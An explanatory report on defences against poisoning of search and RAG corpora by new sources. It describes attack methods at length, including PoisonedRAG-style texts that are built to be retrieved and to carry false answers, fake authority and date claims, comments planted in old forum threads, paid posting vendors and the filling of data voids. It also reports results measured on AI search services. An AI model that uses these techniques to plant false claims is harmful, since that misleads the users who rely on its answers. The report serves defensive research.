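# Defences against poisoning of retrieval corpora by newly added sources

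## How new sources enter a retrieval system

A retrieval system, such as a web search engine, answers a query by searching a stored collection of documents, its corpus, and returning those that match best. Many language models now depend on retrieval too, because their training stops at some date. Retraining a model takes weeks or months, according to testimony in the U.S. government's antitrust case against Google (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) avoids this delay by fetching documents for each question and having the model answer from them.

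A corpus that accepted nothing new would be easy to protect but soon useless, so operators admit pages, accounts and documents from strangers, some of whom want to change the system's answers. The defences are largely rules about new sources. A source is whatever the rule counts as one publisher: a web domain, an account on a platform, or the person who submits a document. A new source has little or no history in the system. An admission rule is a test that a source or document must pass before the system can retrieve it. An ageing rule delays or discounts a source until it has existed, or behaved well, for some time. A rate limit restricts how much a source may add in a given period, and an influence cap limits how much one source, or all new sources together, can change a result.

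### From publication to the results page

Suppose a retired engineer registers a domain and publishes a single page on repairing a water pump whose maker has gone out of business. The web has no central registry of pages, as Google explains in its guide to how Search works, so a search engine first has to discover the page's URL. It usually does this by following a link from a page it already knows. The engineer has no such link, but he can submit a sitemap, a list of his site's pages. Submitting one is free, including for an attacker.

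Next, a crawler, a program that downloads pages, may visit the site. Software decides which sites to crawl, how often, and how many pages to fetch from each. According to Google's *Optimize your crawl budget*, the number of pages depends on crawl demand and on a crawl capacity limit, which is meant to avoid overwhelming the site's server. A trade report, *Google updates crawl budget docs*, states that every site now starts with the same conservative capacity limit, which may later rise depending on the server's behaviour and the site's usefulness for search. This rate limit might considerably delay the crawling of fifty thousand pages on a new host, but a single page about a pump fits easily within it.

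During indexing, the next step, Google analyses the page and stores what it learns in the index, the database that queries run against. The admission rules have most of their effect at this stage. Google groups pages with similar content and picks one to represent the group, so a copied page may never appear under its own address. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google also scores the pages it crawls and tries to keep spam-heavy ones out. According to an exhibit in the case, removing duplicates takes Google from a trillion extracted links to about 100 billion that it processes for possible indexing. Even a page that breaks no rule is not guaranteed a place in the index.

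The data that the court ordered Google to share with rivals include, for each URL, the time Google first saw it, the time of the last crawl and a spam score. An ageing rule needs a first-seen date, but Google may record the date without demoting new pages.

A search engine may not need an explicit waiting period for new pages. Ranking combines many signals, including a page's quality and its popularity, and popularity takes time to build. Google's PageRank, for example, scores a page by the number and importance of the links that lead to it. The engineer's page has no incoming links or visitors, so it is delayed much as it would be under an ageing rule. It still has some chance of ranking well, because the court also found that quality measures come largely from sources other than user behaviour.

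Google's guide to its ranking systems describes "query deserves freshness" systems, which favour recent pages where searchers would expect them. After an earthquake, for example, a search for "earthquake" should bring up news as well as general advice on preparation. An ageing rule that held back every new page would prevent this. The guide also describes an influence cap, the site diversity system, which generally shows no more than two listings from one site among the top results, except where Google judges more listings to be especially relevant.

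### The top k and the written answer

However large the corpus, a system passes on only the best k documents, where k is a small number such as 5 or 20. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, set out how this works in a dense retriever, a common type that compares texts by meaning. One encoder turns the query q into a list of numbers, another does the same for each passage p, and the system multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products:

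sim(q, p) = E_q(q) · E_p(p)

The retriever then returns the k passages with the highest scores, so a new passage only has to outscore the one in k-th place. If k is 5 and the fifth-best passage out of several million scores 0.71, a new one that scores 0.72 replaces it. The scoring formula has no term for who wrote a passage, how old it is, or how many others came from the same author. Rules that use this information have to apply before this step, by keeping passages out of the corpus, or after it, by reordering or discarding the results.

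More steps follow in AI search, where a public service searches the web and writes an answer with citations. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. The service rewrites the question into search queries, and a web-search backend retrieves candidates. A reranker then scores these for relevance and credibility, and a language model writes the answer from the selection. The service therefore chooses among links that ordinary search would leave the user to compare.

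Google's version adds what it calls query fan-out. In Google's example, a question about a lawn full of weeds may produce three further queries, on herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention. Each extra query produces another list of results in which a page can appear. If a cap of two listings per site applied to each of the four lists separately, one site could still put up to eight pages in front of the model, so caps for AI search have to count a site's pages across all the lists used for an answer.

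To appear in Google's generative features, a page must be in the index and eligible to appear with a snippet, and its site must be included in those features through Search Console, Google's dashboard for site owners. These requirements include no minimum age. The retrieval behind an answer can also differ from ordinary search. The court found that Google grounds its Gemini models (anchors their answers in retrieved text) with FastSearch, which is quicker than full Search because it retrieves fewer documents, but returns lower-quality results. Protections that depend on the full ranking may be weaker when FastSearch is used.

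A source that reaches the top k may still have little influence on the answer. Liu and colleagues, reviewing earlier measurements, note that AI-search services do not cite every page they visit and rely more on some cited pages than on others. An influence cap can also be applied at this last stage, by limiting how much the answer can rely on any one source.

### Three kinds of system

The same rule can be easy to apply in one system and impossible in another, depending on who may add documents and what the operator can find out about them.

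| System | Who may add documents | What the operator can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | Anyone who can register a domain, or an account on someone else's site | Links, first-seen and crawl dates, clicks, spam scores; often not the person behind a page |
| AI search | The same public | The same, if the operator runs its own index; otherwise whatever its search supplier passes on |
| Closed RAG corpus | People whom the organisation lets upload, and the authors of any outside material it imports | Who submitted each document and when, if it keeps a log; few links or clicks to judge by |

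AI search systems often depend on a supplier. According to the court's findings, Meta grounds its models through a Google search interface, and Microsoft's Copilot relies heavily on the ranking of Bing, Microsoft's own search engine. OpenAI asked Google for a similar arrangement, and Google declined. Customers who ground their models through Google's cloud service Vertex AI receive information from the search results but not the ranked results. An operator in that position who wants to use an ageing rule may have no date to apply it to.

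A closed corpus is safer in one respect, because the organisation can make every contributor log in. But "closed" usually means that search access is restricted, and outsiders may still have written some of the text. A help-desk assistant that searches past support tickets, for example, draws on text from every customer who ever filed one. Research on this entry point covers attacks more than defences. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 135 works by the point in the pipeline where each one mainly acts. Of the 64 papers that mainly present attacks, 42 describe planting material before retrieval, while 4 of the 56 that mainly present defences work at the corresponding layer, on the integrity and provenance of stored documents. Most published defences start working after a bad document has entered the corpus, though private practice could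 be better, since the survey counts only papers.

### Poisoning, floods, Sybil identities and data voids

Corpus poisoning means adding documents to a corpus to change the results or answers the system gives. A parts dealer might falsely claim on a web page that the engineer's pump needs a seal only he sells, hoping that assistants will repeat it. Unlike training-data poisoning, which changes the model by altering the examples it learns from, corpus poisoning leaves the model and the retriever unchanged, so deleting the documents should undo it.

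A flood is a large number of documents or sources that coordinated actors add in a short time, such as two thousand pages about the seal over one weekend. The nearest category in Google's spam policies is "scaled content abuse", which means generating many pages primarily to manipulate rankings. Google's examples include creating multiple sites to hide the scale.

That trick relies on Sybil identities, which look separate but are controlled by one actor. If the dealer opens forty forum accounts and recommends the seal from each, a reader sees what appear to be forty satisfied customers. Floods and Sybil identities often occur together, but they need different defences, because forty accounts that each post once a month will pass most rate limits, and two thousand pages under one name involve no false identity.

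A data void is a query for which few reliable documents exist. A new passage can enter the top k results by outscoring the current k-th passage, and in a data void that score is low. Liu and colleagues created a data void by inventing a concept with no prior presence on the web, so that any later mention could be traced to their own posts. Most of the AI-search platforms they measured went on to cite it. Google says it displays a content advisory when its systems lack confidence in the overall quality of the results for a search. Withholding new documents altogether would be a harsher response, and it would exclude reliable documents as well as poisoned ones. For an obscure pump, the only reliable page may be a new one.

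### What counts as one source

Every rule about new sources must define what counts as a source, and that choice can determine whether the rule has any effect. Suppose an account opened yesterday posts this morning on a forum whose domain is twenty years old. A minimum-age rule would hold the post back if it applied to accounts, but not if it applied to domains.

Google applies different rules to different units. It sets crawl budgets by hostname, so www.example.com and code.example.com have separate budgets. For its two-listing cap, it generally treats subdomains as part of one root domain. It records first-seen dates for individual URLs. It generally presumes that a page, even a new one, matches the quality of the other pages on its domain, so the forum post benefits from the reputation its forum has built over twenty years.

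Google's site reputation policy restricts third-party content that appears on a host site mainly to exploit the host's established ranking signals. Google lists sites designed for user-generated content, such as forums, among its examples of what the policy does not cover, although spammy posts there fall under another policy. If Google finds a breach, it may take manual action against the pages for searchers outside the European Economic Area. For searchers inside it, Google may categorise that part of the site as separate from the main domain, after which the part ranks on its own merits over time.

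If a search engine counts accounts instead of domains, it may lack the forum's record of when each account opened. Liu and colleagues use the term "citation-governance gap" for cases where one company repeatedly cites a domain and another decides who may post there. They tested 22 publishing platforms, all tied to domains that AI search cites, and 15 had low or medium barriers both to opening an account and to posting. Opening many accounts is also cheaper than registering many domains, so a rule that gives each account equal weight favours whoever opens the most. A strict domain count, however, is unfair to honest forum members, because thousands of them would have to share two listings.

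A domain's age can mislead even when the domain has only one owner, because that owner may have bought it recently. Google's policies describe people buying expired domains for the reputation they earned under previous owners, and give the example of casino content on a former elementary school's site. Closed corpora have a similar problem, since an employee of ten years may upload a supplier's manual whose author has no record.

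### The assumed attacker

The rules need to guard against an attacker who can only publish through ordinary channels. He can register domains, open accounts, post, and submit documents wherever the public can or his own login lets him. He cannot edit the ranking code, the model or other people's documents, so hacked sites and bribed engineers are out of scope. Liu and colleagues define their publisher similarly, as someone who uses AI search only as a normal user and has no access to its indexes or ranking logic. They distinguish a minimal publisher, who posts by hand, from an operational one, who pays for tools to warm up accounts, coordinate posts and fake engagement, and the rules have to hold against both.

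This attacker is weaker than the one in much of the research on RAG poisoning, where the experimenter writes documents directly into the corpus. Direct insertion is a fair model of a closed collection that accepts every upload, but on the open web it skips discovery, crawling and indexing, which include most of the points where an admission rule or a rate limit could act. Success rates from such experiments therefore apply only to documents that are already in the corpus.

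## How a few added documents change an answer

A poisoned document in the corpus changes an answer only if the retriever returns it for the attacker's chosen question and the language model adopts its claim. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) stated both conditions formally in *PoisonedRAG* and built an attack on them. Later researchers have used this attack as a baseline.

### The retrieval and generation conditions

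Suppose the attacker picks M questions, Q_1 to Q_M, and a false answer R_i for each. He adds a set of documents Γ to the clean corpus D. With E(Q_i; D ∪ Γ) standing for the top k documents from the enlarged corpus, he wants to maximise

(1/M) · Σ I[ LLM(Q_i, E(Q_i; D ∪ Γ)) = R_i ]

where I is 1 if the model gives the false answer and 0 otherwise. This quantity is the attack success rate, the share of targeted questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer.

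The formula implies two conditions for each added document P. The retrieval condition is that P is among the top k for its question. The generation condition is that the model gives the false answer when P is the only text it receives. Zou and colleagues call both necessary, but only the first strictly is, because a document outside the top k never reaches the model. The second is more of a working test, since a document that produces the false answer on its own may fail to do so when four legitimate documents contradict it.

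The two conditions, being retrieved and changing the answer, can conflict. A page containing only the question "Which seal fits this pump?" would match that question almost perfectly but give the model nothing to base an answer on. A long essay in praise of the dealer's seal might change the answer but rank too low to reach the model. Zou and colleagues therefore built each text from two parts, the first to get it retrieved and the second to change the answer. An attacker who knows the retriever can optimise the first part mathematically, but making it resemble the expected question requires no such knowledge and worked about as well in their tests.

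### Five texts among millions

They tested the attack on three public question sets, each with its own corpus. The Natural Questions corpus has 2.7 million texts and the HotpotQA corpus has 5.2 million, both from Wikipedia. The MS-MARCO corpus has 8.8 million texts from the web. From each set they took 100 questions with short factual answers, had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each, and added five texts per question to the corpus. The retriever passed its top five texts to the model.

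Before the attack, the system, running on Google's PaLM 2, answered 70 to 83% of the questions correctly. Afterwards it gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions from Natural Questions, 99% of those from HotpotQA and 91% of those from MS-MARCO, although the attacker had no access to the retriever or the model. Across eight models, all from 2023 or earlier, the share of questions that got the attacker's answer ranged from 88 to 99%.

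A larger corpus gave little protection, because an added text still had to outscore only the k-th ranked passage to be retrieved. With 21 million Wikipedia passages, attack success rates were 94 to 100%.

Some of the test conditions favoured the attacker, who knew the exact wording of each question and could place texts directly in the corpus. The model's instructions, printed in an earlier version, *PoisonedRAG* (2024), were also to answer from the supplied texts and admit ignorance if they held no answer, which discouraged it from using its own knowledge. Relaxing the conditions lowered the success rate to 79 to 93% when Zou and colleagues reworded the questions before retrieval, and to 52 to 72% against an agent that searched in several steps.

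Attacks that met only one condition show why both matter. On Natural Questions, texts that only repeated the question filled all five places but produced the false answer just 3% of the time. The passages of Zhong and colleagues, which are optimised for retrieval and make no sense to a reader, did no better. False texts with nothing added to aid retrieval filled 48% of the places and succeeded on 69% of questions. On HotpotQA, however, the same kind of text filled 99% of the places and succeeded every time. A filter that looks for signs of retrieval tricks would have found none in those texts.

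The attack also succeeded more often with each added text, until there were enough poisoned texts to fill all five retrieval slots. Retrieving more texts diluted the poisoned ones, but when five of the 50 retrieved texts were poisoned, the system still gave the false answer to 41% of the HotpotQA questions.

Removing exact duplicates had no effect, because GPT-4 had worded each poisoned text differently. A filter based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model, could catch most of the poisoned texts only by rejecting a large share of the clean ones. General quality checks would probably miss the attack too, because only 0.3% of 1,000 untargeted questions retrieved a poisoned text, and none of the answers changed as a result.

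### One, three or five documents per query

In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the first poisoned document from that of the rest. They measured only retrieval, and no model wrote answers. They used two small collections: SciFact (5,183 documents and 300 queries about scientific claims) and NFCorpus (3,633 documents and 323 queries about nutrition and medicine).

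Each poisoned document repeated the query and added other text. The table gives results for a hybrid retriever, which merges a ranking by shared words with a ranking by meaning. Exposure is the share of queries for which at least one poisoned document aimed at that query reached the top ten. Ranking quality is nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant documents rank nearer the top.

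| Poisoned documents per query | SciFact: exposure | SciFact: ranking quality | NFCorpus: exposure | NFCorpus: ranking quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.465 | 0% | 0.267 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.328 | 88.9% | 0.230 |
| 3 | 100% | 0.232 | 90.7% | 0.186 |
| 5 | 100% | 0.183 | 91.0% | 0.160 |

The first poisoned document accounts for nearly all the exposure to poisoning. Additional ones mainly push legitimate documents down or out of the search results. On SciFact, 66% of queries had at least one relevant document in the top ten before the attack, compared with 65% after one poisoned document was added and 55% after five. Limiting an attacker to one document would therefore keep most of the legitimate evidence in the results passed to the model, along with the poisoned document.

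These documents were not disguised, and a filter that rejected near-copies of the query removed them, though it also degraded legitimate results somewhat. Newer retrieval methods can have the same weakness. With BGE-small, a pretrained dense retriever, five documents that only repeated the query reached 100% exposure on both collections.

An attacker rarely knows exactly how someone will phrase a question, so Sung and colleagues also tested attacks that used only some of a query's words. They took the 162 SciFact queries with at least eight usable terms (distinct words, excluding very short and very common ones). Five documents containing two of those terms, picked at random, reached the top ten for 39.5% of the queries. With four terms, about 40% of the average query, the figure was 89.5%. The attack succeeded even more often on NFCorpus, but that result is less informative because NFCorpus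 queries average 2.5 usable terms, so two terms are often the whole query.

They then compared an attack on one query at a time with an attack on all queries at once. Five documents aimed at a single query made up 0.10% of the SciFact collection and cut the hybrid retriever's ranking quality for that query from 0.465 to 0.183. Poisoning every query took 1,500 documents, 22% of the enlarged collection, and lowered average quality a little further, to 0.138. The extra damage came from documents written for one query appearing in the results for another. With the meaning-based retriever on NFCorpus, an average of seven of the top ten results were poisoned. An operator who watches the overall proportion of suspicious documents would notice the mass attack but could easily miss an attack on a single query, even though it does most of the same harm to that query.

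### When one document is enough

An attacker who adds five poisoned texts can easily outnumber the relevant texts that a query retrieves. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined 50 queries from Natural Questions and found that for most of them, fewer than three of the top five texts were relevant. An attacker who adds only one text cannot outnumber the legitimate ones, so he has to make the model favour his text over them.

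The CorruptRAG attack presents the accepted answer as out of date. AuthChain, the attack in *One Shot Dominance* (2025), covers every element of the question and adds claims of institutional backing and a recent date. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a false account of how expert opinion changed. All three attacks depend on the document's claims about its own date and authority. A defence should give such claims no weight and rely instead on dates and identities the system itself has recorded.

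Lu and colleagues also compared the attacks under a common limit of one document per question. The ranges below cover four models.

| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, cut to one document | 30–46% | 22–46% | 34–43% |
| CorruptRAG, stronger variant | 73–77% | 55–63% | 58–62% |
| AuthChain | 80–83% | 67–70% | 53–61% |
| ToxicRAG | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% |

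The conditions favoured the attacker. For Natural Questions, the corpus held between 115 and 127 clean passages and 100 poisoned ones, so almost any search would return at least one poisoned passage. The HotpotQA corpus had 200 clean passages. The models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and each figure comes from a single run. The attacks may also have been tested on different samples of questions, so differences of a few points between them mean little.

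MS-MARCO, with 9,139 clean passages, was a harder test of retrieval. A ToxicRAG document reached the top five for only 66% of questions, yet the attack succeeded on 61 to 63%. This suggests that a retrieved ToxicRAG document usually determined the model's answer.

The best evidence for a corpus of realistic size is the original test of AuthChain, run by the attack's own designers. *One Shot Dominance* reports average success rates of 77.8% on Natural Questions, 87.0% on HotpotQA and 81.5% on MS-MARCO, with one added document per question, the full corpora and six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. When Lu and colleagues reran the attack, it did clearly worse on HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, though they used different models. The exact rate is therefore uncertain, but in both tests one document changed the answer to more than half of the targeted questions.

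A poisoned document's position within the top five seems to matter less than its content. On Natural Questions, a poisoned document ranked first for 90% of questions under the one-document version of PoisonedRAG and for 47% under ToxicRAG, yet ToxicRAG succeeded at least about twice as often. An ageing rule that moves new documents down only a place or two and leaves them in the top k may achieve little.

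### New text on an old page

An attacker on the open web can add text to a page that search engines already return, so he may not need to create a new document. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested this in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. Deep-research agents run many web searches for one question and write a long report with citations.

The attacker cannot predict those searches but may not need to, because the same page can come up for different questions on a topic. The researchers ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Pages with user-generated content, mostly Reddit threads, made up 17 to 23% of the URLs retrieved. For each agent, at least ten of the 11 topics had such a page that came up for more than one question.

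For each agent and topic, the researchers chose the community page that the agent had retrieved most often. They added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the page's search snippet, the short extract shown with a search result. They altered the snippet on its way to the agent, so nothing false appeared on the public web, and the added words had no effect unless the agent's own searches returned the page.

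The agent received the text in 57 to 76% of runs, depending on the system. Its report cited the page in 34 to 61% of runs and named the invented product or business in 22 to 37%. (The abstract gives 38 to 51% as the citation rate, but in the detailed results that range is how often the report named the product or business when the agent had received the text.) Altering three pages per topic raised the share of reports naming the product or business to between 33 and 46%.

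These rates assume that the new words appear in the snippet, but a comment deep in a real thread might not appear there. The researchers therefore gave the agents whole Reddit threads, adding about 130 words to the end of each of three threads. The added text made up less than 4% of the retrieved text, but 18 to 31% of reports still named the invention. The setup also helped the attacker because the researchers picked the pages from the agents' own search records, while an outsider would have to guess them from ordinary searches.

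Results varied widely by topic. For questions about weight-loss supplements, the chosen page never came up because the agents found few recurring community pages. After an early draft of the study appeared, moderators of supplement forums reported real attempts of this kind. The researchers then ran 460 questions about poorly documented supplements through Co-STORM, and 10% of the resulting reports named a compound that does not exist.

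They counted citations in commercial agents' reports rather than attacking the agents, which would have meant posting falsehoods on the live web. In Gemini Deep Research's reports, 12.1% of citations led to user-generated pages, compared with 0.4% in OpenAI Deep Research's. Exposure may therefore vary widely between products, although an agent can also use a page without citing it.

Removing user-generated content stops this attack, except when the poisoned content is on a community site missing from the blocklist. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov tested this defence on Co-STORM by blocking eight large platforms. The agent ran no extra searches to compensate, and it retrieved an average of 10.2 pages per question, down from 12.5. An automated grader's score for the reports fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, and a measure of source variety fell from 0.604 to 0.585. The abstract says that blocking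 degrades the reports, which is a stronger claim than these small changes support. The researchers respond that neither measure is good at detecting the loss of first-hand experience.

Screening each text would be less drastic. The researchers calculated that having a language model check every user-generated snippet would increase model calls by 7 to 11%, while checking every retrieved page would increase them by 33 to 61%. They did not test how many poisoned texts such a check would catch.

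In tests, perplexity filters distinguished poisoned snippets from real users' posts only somewhat better than chance. The poisoned snippets read more smoothly, so a filter against odd text would have removed the honest posts first. Looking for anomalies in the finished report also failed. A poisoned report resembled the clean report on the same question more closely than clean reports on related questions resembled one another, as might be expected when the attack changes only a sentence or two. An operator would also not normally have a clean version for comparison.

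### What a limit on volume can do

Suppose a forum lets each new account post three times a day. A parts dealer who wants to sell his pump seal needs only one post, in an old thread about the pump that already appears in search results. Any rate limit that allows posting would let him do this. A minimum age for pages or domains wouldn't stop him either, because the thread is already old. A rule that counts documents may miss his comment, because it is added to an existing page.

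The limit is more effective against an attacker who wants to change many answers. Documents written for one question seldom affect others, as the test on untargeted questions showed, so a thousand false answers would take roughly a thousand documents, or about eleven months of posting at three a day from one account. The protection is weaker where many questions lead to the same page, because the Cornell Tech results show that one comment there can affect answers on a whole topic. A limit also makes cruder methods less effective. PoisonedRAG, which depends on outnumbering genuine texts, succeeded on fewer than half of the questions when Lu and colleagues allowed it one document per question.

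To protect the answer to a single question, a defence has to act on the one document that could change it. It can refuse the document, hold it back until someone has had time to challenge it, or let it in but combine sources so that no single one decides the answer.

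## How quickly new posts reach AI search answers

Some AI search services cite a post within a day of its publication, which leaves little time for anyone to challenge a false one. The most detailed measurements come from Liu and colleagues at Fudan University, who studied ten services in March and April 2026. They recorded which sites the services cite, tried to open accounts and post on those sites, and then published invented claims to see whether they appeared in answers.

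### Which sites the services cite

The researchers asked the same 120 questions about products, technical details, news and opinions to four services from the English-language web (ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok and Perplexity) and six from the Chinese-language web (DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi, Qwen, Wenxin and Yuanbao). The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 domains. More than a third of the citations came from Grok, because it cited an average of 52 pages per question, compared with 6.5 for Qwen.

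Some services concentrate their citations on a few domains far more than others. Wenxin's 20 most-cited domains received 71% of its citations, compared with 21% for DeepSeek's. The most-cited domain also varies: it was Reddit for Google AI and Grok, and YouTube for Perplexity. 26% of citations from Doubao, which belongs to ByteDance, went to ByteDance's own domains, more than 13 times the share those domains received from the other services. An attacker would therefore choose where to post based on which service they wanted to influence.

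On average, 8.2 of the ten domains that each service cited most let ordinary users publish. The share of cited pages that ordinary users posted may differ, since a cited YouTube video, for example, may come from a broadcaster.

### What a new account can post

Liu and colleagues tried to register three accounts on each of 22 publishing platforms and publish up to 20 harmless posts from each account. Nineteen platforms had low or medium barriers to opening an account, and most of these required little more than an email address or phone number. Review took minutes or caused no visible delay on 18 platforms, while limits on posting varied more.

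| What a new account could do | Publishing platforms |
|---|---|
| Publish 20 posts without meeting a limit | Autohome, Baidu Tieba, Douyin, Facebook, GitHub, LinkedIn, QQ Channel, SMZDM, Taobao, YouTube (videos) |
| Publish up to a daily limit | CSDN and Medium (2), Instagram (3–4), Zhihu (3–5), Bilibili and Sohu (5), NetEase (6), Baijiahao (15) |
| Publish only after building a record | Reddit (points from other users' votes), Toutiao (1,000 followers and an average of 50 reads per article) |
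| Not publish | Sina Blog (registration blocked), Yahoo (media partners only) |

The requirements at Reddit and Toutiao hinder an attacker who needs only one post more than a daily limit does, because a new account has to gain other users' approval before it can post freely. Reddit's communities are also strict about deleting posts.

An attacker can avoid the wait by hiring someone who already has suitable accounts. Liu and colleagues paid a vendor $14 to publicise a research method they had made up. Within 28 minutes of payment, the vendor had published 13 posts on five platforms. Four were on Toutiao, where a new account could not have posted. The vendor's accounts had histories of posting about unrelated commercial subjects, so a minimum account age would not necessarily have stopped them.

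An hour after the vendor finished, Doubao cited one of the posts on Sohu and repeated details that no service had given before the purchase. This shows that a paid campaign can get from an order to an AI answer in under an hour and a half. However, one purchase is too few to estimate a success rate, and the invented method had no competing pages.

### Tests with invented claims

For their main experiment, the researchers wrote 27 articles, one per topic on three topics for each of nine publishing platforms that the AI services favoured. They planted details in each article, such as a made-up statistic, so that they could recognise its content in an answer even if the answer didn't cite it. They then questioned all ten services every day for a week.

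Of the 1,004 responses, 17.5% cited one of the articles and 7.5% repeated a planted detail. Nearly three quarters of the responses that cited an article were about one topic, a nonexistent engineering concept. The table shows how often each service used the articles from the day it first cited one on that topic, so it leaves out earlier responses and services that never cited the articles.

| Topic | Services that cited an article | Responses with a citation | Responses with a planted detail |
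|---|---|---|---|
| Invented engineering concept | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |
| Whether AI will replace junior programmers | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |

The articles may have done poorly on the question about programmers because they competed with a lot of existing writing on the subject. Competition explains the keyboard result less well, because the keyboard was as fictitious as the engineering concept. But the questions about the keyboard asked for comparisons and buying advice, so pages about real keyboards may have competed with the articles. Liu and colleagues do not claim to have isolated the cause.

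The systems sometimes cited an article that had not shaped the answer. For the invented concept, Perplexity cited an article in 37% of the counted responses but never repeated a planted detail, so counting citations alone would overstate the effect on its users. Doubao repeated a planted detail in 66% of its counted responses.

Speed also varied. Doubao cited the invented concept on the first day, and ChatGPT and Wenxin followed between the third and fifth days. Qwen never cited it, but it cited articles on both other topics on the first day, so the missing citation does not show that Qwen holds new pages back.

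The researchers then repeated the test with ten more invented topics, including a toy, a theme park and a bookstore. They published only three posts per topic, on Sohu, YouTube and CSDN, which had worked best before. Nine of the ten topics appeared in at least one service's answers, four of them on the first day and five on the second. The services seem to have misread the name of the tenth product, a scented storage box. Over the week, 32% of 2,100 responses cited a post and 29% repeated a planted detail. DeepSeek cited none of the posts in either experiment.

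The replication is good evidence that a few posts can fill a data void quickly. It is much weaker evidence about subjects with established coverage, because all ten topics were newly invented.

### More posts, with smaller returns

To test whether publishing more articles increases citations, Liu and colleagues published between one and 20 articles on Sohu about each of six invented products. Across the ten services, the product with one article received 24 citations and the product with 20 articles received 128, or 6.4 per article.

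| Articles on Sohu | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 24 | 61 | 65 | 80 | 98 | 128 |

The number of articles may not explain all of the increase. Each column covers a different invented product, and the researchers published the articles at different times. In the replication, each topic had three posts, but the share of responses with a citation ranged from 0 to 58% across topics. Differences of this kind could also explain why the results jumped between one article and two but barely changed between two and five.

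A single article was enough to attract citations, but ChatGPT and Qwen cited none of the articles, no matter how many were published. At Sohu's limit of five posts a day, one account could publish all 20 articles in four days.

### Citations to deleted pages

Deleting a poisoned document from the open web should undo its effect only once the deletion reaches any copies that AI services keep. Liu and colleagues deleted all 27 articles from the main experiment after taking their measurements on day 11, then kept asking questions until day 15. Citations fell, but Doubao still cited the invented concept on all four remaining days, and several other services cited it occasionally. Citations for the question about programmers had stopped by day 12.

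Stored copies are one possible reason. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, ran their own web servers, edited pages after AI services had fetched them, and asked the services about the pages again. OpenAI's service began to give updated answers after about 30 minutes, while Anthropic's and xAI's gave outdated ones for a day or more. Even after OpenAI's service had fetched the new version, about 60% of its later answers still reflected the old one. All three services also largely ignored the website setting that specifies how long others may reuse a page.

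Chen and colleagues did not test Doubao, so Doubao may have cited the deleted pages for another reason, such as a search index that still listed them. Either way, if someone harmed by a false post persuades a forum to remove it, the answers may stay wrong for several days.

### Forty posts without a citation

All the successes described so far came from publishing platforms that AI services already cite. Liu and colleagues also tested how much the platform matters, using five obscure travel destinations. For each destination, they wrote two articles of similar length and structure, and published one on a favoured platform and the other on a platform that the services rarely or never cited. They then added posts on the less-favoured side until a service used one.

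The article on the favoured platform appeared first in all five pairs. The most successful of the less-favoured platforms needed 20 posts to get a citation. The least successful was a self-hosted site running the publishing program WordPress, where 40 posts produced no citation within a week.

That looks like strong protection against new websites, but the reason is uncertain. Liu and colleagues do not give the site's age or say whether other sites linked to it. Crawlers may never have visited the site, or the services may have found the posts and selected other pages instead. The competing pages included the researchers' own article on the favoured platform, which answered the same questions with conflicting details. A week is also too short to tell whether the services excluded the site or were slow to find it.

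### A journalist's blog post that worked

In February 2026, Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, published an article ranking technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself in first place. He posted it on a personal site that gets little traffic. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact, he says in Scientific American's interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory—by hacking AI*. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), the article took 20 minutes to write, and Anthropic's Claude did not present the ranking as fact.

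The most obvious explanation is a lack of competition. Google's search-trend data for the subject was a flat line, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*. That data measures searches, not pages, but few people are likely to have written about something that nobody looks up. The travel destinations in the Fudan test were also obscure, but they were real places, and at least one rival article was already being cited.

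This explanation fits a later attempt by Katie Notopoulos, a Business Insider reporter, who published a competing article that named her the champion but failed to displace Germain. By then the BBC had reported on his experiment and several blogs had mentioned it, which Germain thinks gave him an advantage in search. The BBC report had explained that his claim was false, yet the AI answer Notopoulos got still named him the champion. The first page to fill a data void may be hard to dislodge, even with a correction.

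The website's standing could matter too. Search engines may have been crawling Germain's site for years, and other sites probably link to it because he is a working journalist. If so, an ageing rule that applied to domains would treat his new article differently from the WordPress posts, which may have come from a source with no history.

Chance and selection further weaken the comparison. Germain's test would have attracted less attention if it had failed. He repeated it, though, with an article about traffic police who hula-hoop, and Scientific American's interviewer found that claim in Google's AI Overview during their conversation. The two tests also used different questions at different times. Publishing the same article about an invented subject on a new domain and an old one would separate the effect of the site from that of the competition, but neither Germain nor the Fudan group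 did this.

It is hard to say how often people ask questions that so few sources compete to answer. According to BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini*, Google has said that about 15% of searches in 2025 had never been made before. Old pages can answer many new questions, so the share of searches that fall into data voids is presumably smaller.

### How old the cited pages are

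If AI services kept new pages out of their answers for a long time, they would mostly cite old ones. In *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?*, Moore and Dunne (2026) measured the age of pages cited by four services and found a median of 5.1 months for Claude, 6.0 for Google's AI Overviews, 7.8 for Gemini and 8.0 for ChatGPT. Both researchers work for Discovered Labs, a company that tracks how often AI services cite its clients.

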